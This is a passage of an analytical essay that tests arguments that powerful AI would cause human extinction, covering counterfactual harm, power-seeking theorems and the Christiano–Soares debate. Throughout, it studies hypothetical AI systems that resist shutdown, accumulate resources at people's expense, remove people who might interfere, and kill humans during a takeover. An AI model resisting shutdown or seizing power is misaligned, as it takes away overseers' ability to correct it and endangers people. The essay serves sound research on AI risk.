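Judging whether a system is to blame for a harm requires a default that represents acceptable conduct. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare the result of an action with the result of a chosen default action. The natural default is a placebo for a new drug and standard practice for a negligent doctor. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent alive, but the second kills about 10 percent of all patients who would have recovered without it. If humanity were the patient and rival AI the disease, two machines with these effects would give humanity the same chance of survival, but only the second might destroy a humanity that would otherwise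 have survived.

Using a prediction of what rivals would have done as the default can also excuse too much. If one machine kills everyone in 2040 and another would have done so in 2041, then judged by the outcome in 2050, the first made no difference. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) rejects this reasoning. In its example, Batman dies of a heart attack when something else would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still harmed him because it caused an outcome worse than a reasonable default. People who expect blame also have a motive to choose a default afterwards that makes them look better. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets prices for the risks of AI agents' actions, therefore requires the contract to specify the safe alternative in advance.

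Deciding whether to build a system requires a different default, one that includes rivals' likely behaviour. The builder should compare the world in which it builds the system with the world in which it doesn't, including how others would respond to each choice. Even an idle machine could frighten another government into building its own.

The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of extinction if at least one of five companies builds a certain kind of system, however many do. Each company expects the other four to go ahead, so it concludes that holding back would not reduce the risk. A government that could stop all five would compare the 40 percent risk with whatever risk remained without such systems. Both calculations are correct, but the companies' calculation is no evidence that the systems are safe.

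A forecast of whether humanity will survive has to include the machine, its rivals and everything else that is likely to happen. A default distribution can contribute to that forecast but can't replace it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictive AI how likely an event is, assuming its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the answer at once. This keeps the AI from making its predictions come true by announcing them. Because this default assumes that nobody acts on the answer, people who are going to act on it need a second forecast that accounts for their reactions.

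## The argument restated as deviation from the present world

A third version of the argument uses the present world as its baseline. Anyone can observe this baseline, whereas a uniform count needs a measure over every possible state and a default distribution needs a forecast of the world without the machine. Today's world is unusually good for people, so a large change that isn't meant to help them will probably make it worse. A powerful machine with almost any goal would make large changes, so it would probably harm us, and if the changes were large enough, it would kill us.

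In this version the machine's strength matters again, because a weak machine can't move the world far. But defenders of this version have to show that powerful machines would move the world far, and in directions unrelated to our welfare.

### Large steps from a good place

The geneticist Ronald Fisher used a simple geometric picture in 1930 to explain why large mutations rarely help an organism that already suits its surroundings. The same picture works here. Imagine human welfare as a hill in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing that matters to people, with welfare falling off equally in every direction from the summit. The present world lies at a distance *d* from the summit, and something moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The move helps only if it ends closer to the summit, which requires

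cos *θ* > *r*/(2*d*)

where *θ* is the angle between the step and the direction of the summit. A tiny step helps about half the time. A step longer than 2*d* never helps, because even in the best direction it overshoots. With 100 dimensions and *d* = 10, a step of length 1 helps about 31 percent of the time, and a step of length 5 only about 0.6 percent.

The phrase "in a random direction" reintroduces a uniform measure, over directions instead of states. A step of length 10 lands exactly on the summit if someone who knows where the summit is chooses the direction.

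Distance also depends on the choice of scale, as it did for pH and concentration. But a change that takes drinking water out of its usual range on one scale also does so on the other. So the restatement is stronger as a claim about leaving the range in which people can live than as a claim about the size of the change.

### Signs of human effort

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how robots can learn what people want from the way people have already arranged their surroundings. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room can infer that the resident has been careful with it. Suppose half the convenient routes across the room would break the vase, and the resident has crossed ten times. If the resident didn't care about the vase, the probability that it would still be intact is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

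Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference more generally. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for some time before the robot arrived and found the state *s*₀. For each candidate set of preferences *θ*, it calculates how Alice would probably have acted. The model of Alice nearly always chooses an action that is much better than the others, but acts almost at random when the options are about equally good. The algorithm then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state:

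*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = sum of *p*(history | *θ*) over all histories ending in *s*₀

It looks for the preferences that make this total as large as possible. The robot acts on a weighted sum of those preferences and the task its owner set.

In one experiment, a toy train stopped if it ran for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and one was left when the robot arrived, with the train still running. The robot was told only to stand at a purple door. A robot that penalized every deviation from the state it found let the train stop, because it counted using the battery as a side effect. A robot with Krakovna's relative-reachability penalty did the same. A robot that simulated the past inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the battery and otherwise stayed at the door. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since the evidence fit that preference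 almost equally well.

Alice had been keeping the train running, which required further change. The state of a room is therefore evidence of what people value, but not a reason to keep the room as it is.

The method requires knowing how the world works, and in these experiments the researchers also hand-picked the features of the world that the robot considered. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robot bodies by having the system learn its own features and a model for running events backwards. Their agent could reproduce a skill after observing a single state from someone performing it well.

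A deeper limit is that the algorithm can miss things that people value but have never had to protect. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. The robot, which knew where she had started, learned nothing about the vase and broke it. Shah and colleagues give oxygen as a larger example. People need it, but it is in the air despite human activity, so their algorithm wouldn't infer that anyone wanted it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems. It is central to human survival, because people depend on the Sun and the atmosphere but arranged neither.

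A forum commenter's version of the argument uses natural selection to fill this gap. Evolution fitted people to this planet, and people then altered it to suit themselves. The commenter argues that the result is astonishingly good for people compared with a random arrangement of matter, so large or random changes will almost surely make it worse. A machine would also have very little information about how people would fare in states unlike any it had observed. Surprises there would mostly be bad, since people would already have brought about any such state that they could foresee was good and could reach. The commenter wanted designers to build this caution into AI systems, but accepted that a system with too little experience might respond by asking to be switched off.

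The claim that people would already have reached any good state they could foresee holds only for states within their power. In 1900, people could see that a world without smallpox would be better, but they didn't eradicate the disease until the late 1970s. Past choices are evidence that the present is better than the alternatives people could have had. A machine powerful enough to threaten everyone could also reach many good states that people so far have not been able to reach.

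### Bodies and minds with limited ranges

Murfet (2024), in *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, gives a reason to fear large changes even if no one has arranged the world well. Like Critch and Krueger, he starts from the fact that human bodies function only within limited ranges of conditions. Our ancestors were exposed to only traces of heavy metals, so our cells never became robust to lead. Powerful technologies often rely on conditions outside these ranges. The heat and pressure inside a nuclear reactor would kill a person, so engineers build a vessel to contain them. Murfet argues that the more extreme the conditions, the more control people need.

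He thinks minds have limits too, and that people can keep a reasonable degree of control over their surroundings only up to a certain speed and complexity. AI systems do what he calls *cognitive work*, which means making directed changes to the information in the world that are unlikely to occur by chance. Many such systems together might make the world too hard for people to predict, even if none of them had a bad goal.

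One reader found the analogy with physical work superficial and asked what took the place of the laws of thermodynamics. Murfet answered that information theory did. The reader also doubted that anyone could track cognitive work the way physicists track energy, since people can copy algorithms.

Murfet's claim about bodies is ordinary biology. His claim about minds is more speculative, and it supports a worry about losing control more directly than a worry about extinction, since people can live in a world they don't understand. The reactor example shows that extreme conditions can be harmless to people outside the vessel, so a machine threatens survival only if it changes the conditions where people live.

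### Variables that a goal leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains why a machine might change those conditions even if its goal doesn't mention them. He writes that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. For instance, if a passenger told a car only to reach the airport as fast as possible, the car would give up any amount of pedestrians' safety to save a second, because their safety isn't part of its objective.

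The extremes come from trade-offs, as in the earlier example of a machine that turned as much matter as possible into a product and left too little for people. The machine would have no reason to change a variable that had no effect on its objective. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) places the remark next to Russell's claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources. If that is right, many variables that seem irrelevant to a goal would be connected to it, because they affect how much the machine can acquire.

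Stuart Armstrong tests the remark on modest targets in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He imagines a system that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If it wants as many widgets as possible, it prefers to take over. If it wants exactly 15, an efficient factory would seem to be enough. But suppose it maximizes the expected value of −(*w* − 15)², where *w* is the number of widgets. That expected value equals

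−(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 15)²

An average of exactly 15 removes only the second term. The system can still raise its score by making output more predictable, perhaps by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

This incentive is limited. If the factory's output has a variance of 4, perfect control of the world can improve the score by at most 4. If the score also included a penalty of more than 4 for taking control, the system would not take control. But a system scored on the number of widgets it made, with no upper limit, could outweigh any fixed penalty by making enough of them.

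### A theorem about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a version of Russell's claim for a world with limited resources, where the machine's objective includes only some of the attributes people care about.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7:

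| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| About 7.1 | 0 | About 14 |

The machine's work helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

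That needn't be a disaster, as the total of 14 shows. To prove that people end up arbitrarily badly off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions. First, for any level of welfare, the feasible states at or above that level must form a *compact* set, which roughly means that moving too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh all the gains.

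The compactness condition is close to the premise that large deviations are bad, so the theorem assumes that premise instead of supporting it. The theorem does show that a machine with an incomplete objective will go too far if it keeps optimizing. This holds from any starting state, so it doesn't matter in the long run whether the present world is unusually good. The starting state affects only how long the early gains last. If the service had started with all four attributes at 5, any further step by the machine would have lowered the total.

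The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, but people can revise it at regular intervals. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also avoid the loss if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. With a suitable objective, each gain for the machine is then also a gain for people. But they acknowledge that this is hard to achieve when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown.

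### The test of industrialization

Industrialization changed the world enormously. According to *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), world output per person rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, which took factories, railways, cars, electricity, computers and other inventions. Over the same period, the population grew from about one billion to about seven billion. If distance from the starting state were all that mattered, industrialization should have threatened human survival.

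A defender can reply that the argument covers only changes that nobody chooses for people's sake, and that people chose most of these industrial changes. Factories made things that people wanted to buy. When engine makers and chemical companies ignored harms such as lead in the air or damage to the ozone layer, other people eventually noticed and changed the rules. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, they revised the objective, but people couldn't do this with the unstoppable systems in *ARCHES*.

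The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend more on the direction of a change than on its size. To predict a powerful machine's effects, we then have to know what it aims at and whether anyone can correct it.

Industrialization also affected animals, though it was seldom done for their benefit. The number of working horses collapsed, while the number of chickens rose because people wanted to eat them. Rats thrive in cities even though residents don't want them. So even a large change made for other reasons can increase a species' numbers.

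### Horses and the price of sparing us

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of their book's online resource. After cars arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. The horses that remained were still useful, for farm work or sport, or belonged to people who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect us to stay useful to a superintelligence, so they think our survival would depend on its caring about us. They doubt that a superintelligence built in a race would care about us even slightly.

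An 80 percent fall in today's human population would mean more than six billion deaths but leave more than a billion people alive, so the resulting state would still be in the survival region. The horse example therefore supports a forecast of catastrophe better than one of extinction.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers a machine that is completely indifferent to people. As in his model with Benson-Tilsen, it could burn the biosphere for energy even if energy were plentiful elsewhere. It might also surround the Sun with collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them might be easier than guarding against a rival.

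Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied that Soares should work out how much the machine would gain. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its growth by closer to a month than a year. The gain from burning the biosphere also looks small by Soares's own figure. He recalled that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area, so the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The Sun offers far more energy, but the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of its light, so the machine would also give up little by leaving us our share.

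Christiano concludes that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay far more than that for many causes, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. If sparing humans requires a machine to give up a share *c* of everything it could have, it will spare them whenever it is willing to give up more than *c* for their survival. If *c* is one in a billion, a preference too weak to affect almost any other decision could be enough.

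Because people already exist, an AI only has to leave them alone for them to survive. Another commenter imagined an AI that had absorbed from human culture a respect for the boundaries of other beings. It would have no reason to create humans in a world without them, but it would avoid destroying the ones it found. It wouldn't need to care about humans in particular, and would treat a planet of octopus people the same way. A count of possible states would be a poor guide to the outcome with such an AI, even if it had complete control.

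Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He thinks that making an extremely capable machine care about us even a little is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also thinks a machine is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version of that thing, much as people who wanted to protect nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He doesn't count humans being replaced by such a version as survival.

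Even if sparing people would take few resources, a completely indifferent machine would have no reason to do it, so the dispute is mainly about how likely complete indifference is. Christiano knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence in it. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways for a machine to care a little about the civilization that made it. This is a reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but it doesn't make people safe, since a machine could also slightly prefer that they die. In his reply he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent.

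He thinks three other causes of death are more likely than indifference. AI systems might fight one another and seize resources from people to win. Sparing people may then be a serious disadvantage, because a delay of a few days that would hardly matter to a civilization in the long run could lose one side the war. A relatively weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, because it needed to carry out threats or couldn't otherwise be sure that people were harmless. Or an AI might want something specific that leaves no room for us, such as turning the Earth itself into a data centre.

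Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. That would remove one of Christiano's main dangers, but it would also leave everything to one machine's preferences. Horses could survive as a species because some of their millions of possible owners liked them. If many AI systems shared power, a few that liked humans might be enough to save us, provided we survived the fighting.

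### Naming the steps to extinction

For each cause of death, Christiano starts from a world with people in it and describes how that could change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, develop this approach into a general framework. They examine possible pathways from the present to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human influence, and the barriers along the way, rather than counting states.

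One such pathway starts with a dangerous process involving AI, such as a system pursuing a bad goal or a person misusing a good system. The process affects the real world, the effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail. Civilization then suffers a catastrophe, and people can't preserve or rebuild what they need for a future. Sienicki and Sienicki say that each step needs its own argument. Evidence that AI can cause serious harm supports the early steps, but it doesn't show that nobody would survive the later ones.

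Extinction needs a separate explanation because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and may adapt after a disaster. Financial collapse or even the death of billions would leave survivors. A machine that shut down the power grid would probably leave many people alive, but one that changed the whole atmosphere could reach everyone.

For pathways that pass through a catastrophe, they write the probability of a permanent disaster as

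P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. If a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance and *Q* were 95 percent, the result would be 0.5 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either number. They add a separate term for permanent outcomes without a catastrophe, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

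This approach doesn't need a measure over states. States without humans could fill almost all of the state space and still be hard to reach from here, if enough barriers held. But a list of pathways can miss a route that nobody has thought of, and a capable machine might find one. The barriers may also fail together. If three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand when the failures are independent, but one in ten when a machine that can get past one can get past them all.

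## The argument restated over reachable outcomes

A fourth version of the argument counts only the *reachable set*, the states that a system could bring about from the present one. A thermostat can reach little except worlds very like ours. A machine that could rebuild the planet's surface could reach a vast range of worlds, most of which people couldn't live in. As a system becomes more capable, its reachable set includes more states without humans, so in this version the danger grows with capability.

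### A box of reachable states

Suppose human survival depends on *n* conditions, such as temperature, air pressure and the amount of oxygen in the air. Measure each from its present value, in units chosen so that people can tolerate a shift of up to 1 in either direction. A system can shift each condition by any amount up to *r* in either direction, independently of the others. The reachable set is then an *n*-dimensional box with sides of length 2*r*, and the survival region is a smaller box at its centre with sides of length 2. If outcomes are spread evenly over the reachable box and *r* is above 1,

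share of reachable outcomes with humans = (1/*r*)ⁿ

For smaller values of *r* the share is 1. If the system can move only some of the conditions, *n* counts only those.

| Largest shift (*r*) | One condition moved | Three moved | Ten moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | About 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

The share of reachable outcomes that contain humans falls very quickly when a system can change many conditions at once. If a machine can push each of ten conditions only a tenth further than people can stand, fewer than half of the reachable outcomes contain humans.

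The box also connects the two disputed baselines. While *r* is at most 1, every reachable state contains humans, which fits the default forecast for tomorrow. With seven conditions and *r* = 10, the share of reachable states that contain humans is one in ten million, the same as in the earlier invented example, where each of seven conditions held across a tenth of its possible range. The uniform count therefore describes a system that can reach every possible state.

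If the system's target is independent of human survival, the bits of optimization still cancel, and only the system's reach affects the answer.

A system that can't reach any state without humans can't cause extinction, whatever its goal and whatever measure we use. For any other system, the chance of extinction depends on how likely the system is to bring about each reachable state, and the even spread is only a guess about this. If we spread the outcomes evenly over the square of the shift instead of the shift itself, the reachable set stays the same. But with *r* = 2, humans now remain in 25 percent of outcomes instead of 50 when one condition moves, and in about one in a million when ten do.

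The even spread also leaves out the machine's reasons for acting. If it has no reason to change the air, the air will stay breathable however large *r* is. If it pushes the variables its goal leaves out to extreme values, as Russell fears, people die as soon as *r* passes 1. The model also puts humanity at the centre of every range, although a condition already at 0.9 could become deadly with a shift of just over 0.1. Finally, it assumes that nobody reacts, although people with shelters might survive shifts larger than 1.

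To forecast which of the reachable outcomes will happen, we need to know what a machine would do with the options it has. Several researchers have tried to prove that machines with a wide range of goals would do similar things.

### Resources as reach

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where the agent burned the human region's bits to improve regions it cared about, the agent's resources determine which actions it can take. The agent might be unable to act in a distant region until it has spent resources on getting there. Technology also counts as a resource, because it lets the agent turn some things into others. In terms of the box, *r* grows as the agent gathers resources, and the human region is one of the places where it can gather them.

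The agent is certain to take resources from the human region only if they let it do better elsewhere. If they don't, an indifferent agent still has an optimal strategy that takes them, provided that doing so doesn't interfere with its other plans and eventually recovers the resources it uses, as solar panels recover the energy used to make them. But strategies that leave the region alone may be just as good.

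Their model also allows for trade. An agent trades with people as long as trade brings in more than force would. To use invented numbers, suppose trade yields 10 units of resources, while seizing everything yields 100 but requires a fight. An agent that would lose 95 units in the fight nets only 5, so it trades. If the same agent later becomes strong enough to lose only 5 units in the fight, it nets 95 and stops trading. Its goal hasn't changed, so good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about what it would do once it could reach more outcomes.

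Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the agent's designers. They have to choose a number for the agent's concern for each region, and they would presumably choose a large one for the region where people live. Resources would then flow into that region.

But caring a lot about the human region may not be enough. The agent in the toy universe wants as many 1s as possible. If it cares about the human region at all, every optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them. If people needed the pattern 01010101 to survive, an agent that cared more in this way would bring more resources into the region and still destroy the pattern. Designers would have to give the agent roughly the right idea of what is good for people, as well as a strong interest in them.

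Thorstad also suggests simple safeguards, such as having the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an action non-catastrophic and ignore any action that scores too low. With accurate estimates, that rule would protect the biosphere. The theorem assumes a different decision rule, so it wouldn't apply to this agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that people could avoid the result by giving the agent the right goal or by not building a maximizer. They disagree with Thorstad about how hard either would be, which their model doesn't address.

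### Counting goals by their end states

One can spread probability over goals instead of reachable states and ask where each goal would lead. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for agents in small, fully specified worlds. A goal gives every state a numerical reward, and the agent always acts in the best possible way for that goal. Some of their results concern agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Only where such an agent ends up matters, because the states it passes through on the way don't affect the long-run average.

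Suppose an agent can settle in any of four end states. In one it is shut down, and in the other three it is still running. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 6 of those give the highest reward to shutdown. The other 18 give the agent a reason to keep running, so if all the assignments are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability three in four. With 999 running end states and one shutdown state, the probability is 99.9 percent.

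Turner and colleagues generalize this. They define "most" goals as favouring one thing over another if, for any list of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to states favour it as oppose it. They then prove that agents of this kind tend not to end up in any particular state where they would stay forever, if there are others to choose from. Shutdown is such a state, and an agent that enters it cannot leave, so these agents tend to avoid it altogether. In their Pac-Man example, moving left into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible end states. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

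They define a state's *power*, roughly, as the average over goals of the best future reward an agent could get from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that offers one permanent outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. With two outcomes, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three, it is 3/4. More options therefore mean more power under this definition, which doesn't refer to weapons, money or control over people.

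Even in these small worlds, a majority of goals can favour the less powerful state. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. Only a third of goals favour the move to the more powerful state, because that move is a detour for the rest.

It is also unclear how a machine that keeps its options open would treat humans. Turner and colleagues note that their results suggest that, for most goals, it is better not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. Designers have deliberately used the same idea by penalising agents for making states harder to reach. A world with people in it offers some options that an empty one doesn't, and extinction would be very hard to reverse. But people can also switch a machine off, which would take away nearly all its options. The theorems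 don't show which consideration would matter more to a real machine.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. Their argument applies the uniform measure to goals instead of states of the world, and they acknowledge that giving every assignment of rewards the same weight is a choice. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal.

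### What training leaves open

Real machines don't act optimally, and training shapes their goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the first problem. It shows that a decision-maker will have the same tendency if it is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing some input, such as the goal, can redirect its choices. The paper considers many ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning and some that are far from optimal.

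*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines the effect of training. One of its examples is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

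Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible, which they call *training-compatible* goals. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The argument has three steps.

1. Take a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to.
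2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those returnable states. The agent saw neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. But the agent now prefers to keep running, because it can collect the high reward again and again.
3. If there are *n* returnable states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* such counterparts that don't. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown.

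With three returnable states, the fraction is 3/4, the same as in the example without training. In this model, training does not change the odds in an unfamiliar situation.

That follows from assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list and invite others to relax. They assume that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random, that the new situation has no overlap with the old ones, that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption matters because, if unfamiliar states could have negative rewards, an agent might choose shutdown to avoid receiving them forever.

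CoinRun itself is evidence against a uniform draw. The agent could have learned a goal that fitted its training but led anywhere once the coin moved. It ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. What it had learned carried over to the new situation in a regular way, though a harmful one. To predict whether a more capable system would resist shutdown, we would want to know which patterns its training reinforced, and resisting shutdown could be one of them. We can't learn that by counting the goals that fit the data.

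### Dreams, crimes and swapped rewards

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad challenges the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose there are 97 states in Dreamland and three end states in which the agent stays active in the world. If every assignment of rewards is equally likely, there is a 97 percent chance that the highest reward is in Dreamland. The same reasoning used to predict that an agent will resist shutdown now implies that it will choose to enter Dreamland.

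If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. If it's wrong, presumably a capable agent would see that the dreams are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. Thorstad is inclined toward this answer. But then we also can't give every state equal weight when we compare shutdown with staying active. The same difficulty arose when we counted outcomes by the atom or by the head.

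A defender of the theorems could say that the active states are different, because goals usually concern the world outside the machine and an active machine can affect more of it. That seems reasonable, but it assumes something about which goals machines will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such an assumption.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. He imagines that he could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he strongly prefers to help. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange his preferences would put a crime first, the same fraction as in the shutdown example. Nobody would conclude that he has a 75 percent chance of committing a crime, or that he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him any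 more dangerous.

We trust someone like this because we know a good deal about how people grow up and usually behave, and that is better evidence than the count. We have weaker evidence about a future machine, and people disagree about how weak it is. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect moral learning would be enough to teach a superintelligence that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

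This is good evidence that language models can recognize limits that an instruction leaves out. It is much weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act while pursuing a goal for months, when nobody is asking it about ethics.

### Random desires taken seriously

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what would follow. He considers an agent choosing among *n* acts and looks for kinds of acts it would choose with a probability above 1/*n*, which is the probability each act would have if all were equally likely. He finds that the agent is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

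This agrees with the power-seeking theorems more than it may appear to. An agent that survives usually has more choices later, and Gallow accepts that the two can coincide in particular decisions, but they do not always. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slower if it first built up resources.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what an agent will pursue. He isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, for example, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. One reply is that a superintelligence would have to give up little to get such things. Gallow answers that what an agent gives up depends on what it wants, so anyone who says a superintelligence would give up little is already assuming something about its desires. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental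 Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even Gallow's short list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The more basic worry is the random draw of desires. In an online discussion, Gallow said that he had chosen the most natural way to spread probability over desires, and that anyone who objected should say which distribution to use instead. That is a fair demand of people who claim that most goals lead to power-seeking, but those who think training determines the goals don't need a distribution over all possible desires.

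Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He considers a random agent whose preferences are equally likely to be assigned to the outcomes in any order. The agent can have any goal, but it can't be indifferent to everything. An agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

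Those conditions are demanding, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also compares positions that offer different outcomes, by considering only how wide a range of probabilities each allows. A random agent will often favour the wider range, but he proves that no complete ranking by power can predict its choices. Take four possible outcomes and two kinds of power:

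- The power to veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- The power to promote lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that is satisfied with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth prefers the veto, because it guarantees a good result, while promotion leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers to promote, because that raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. The assumptions about randomness allow nearly all agents to be of the first type, or nearly all to be of the second, so we can't tell which power random agents will usually choose without knowing more about them.

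The difficulty fades as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would do worse with absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems predict most about agents with a good chance of total control, and little about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and even the strongest can't expect to control everything.

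This makes the danger grow with capability in another way. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. It expects 0.6 from cooperating with people, while trying to take over would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It will try only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. An agent that is easier to please might expect 0.95 from cooperating, and would then need a chance above 95 percent. The risk of a takeover therefore depends both on what the agent can achieve and on how satisfied it would be without taking over.

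An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to taking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. This is another symmetry assumption, and developers who train their systems to accept human control are trying to make aversion more likely. How well they succeed is an empirical question. Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

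### From power to a world without humans

These theorems are about options, resources or shutdown. None of them includes a variable for whether humans are alive, so inferring extinction from them requires further steps.

One step in the argument goes from gaining power to taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who doubt that people will manage to align very powerful AI, therefore list AI forming goals that conflict with ours as a separate problem from its tendency to seek power.

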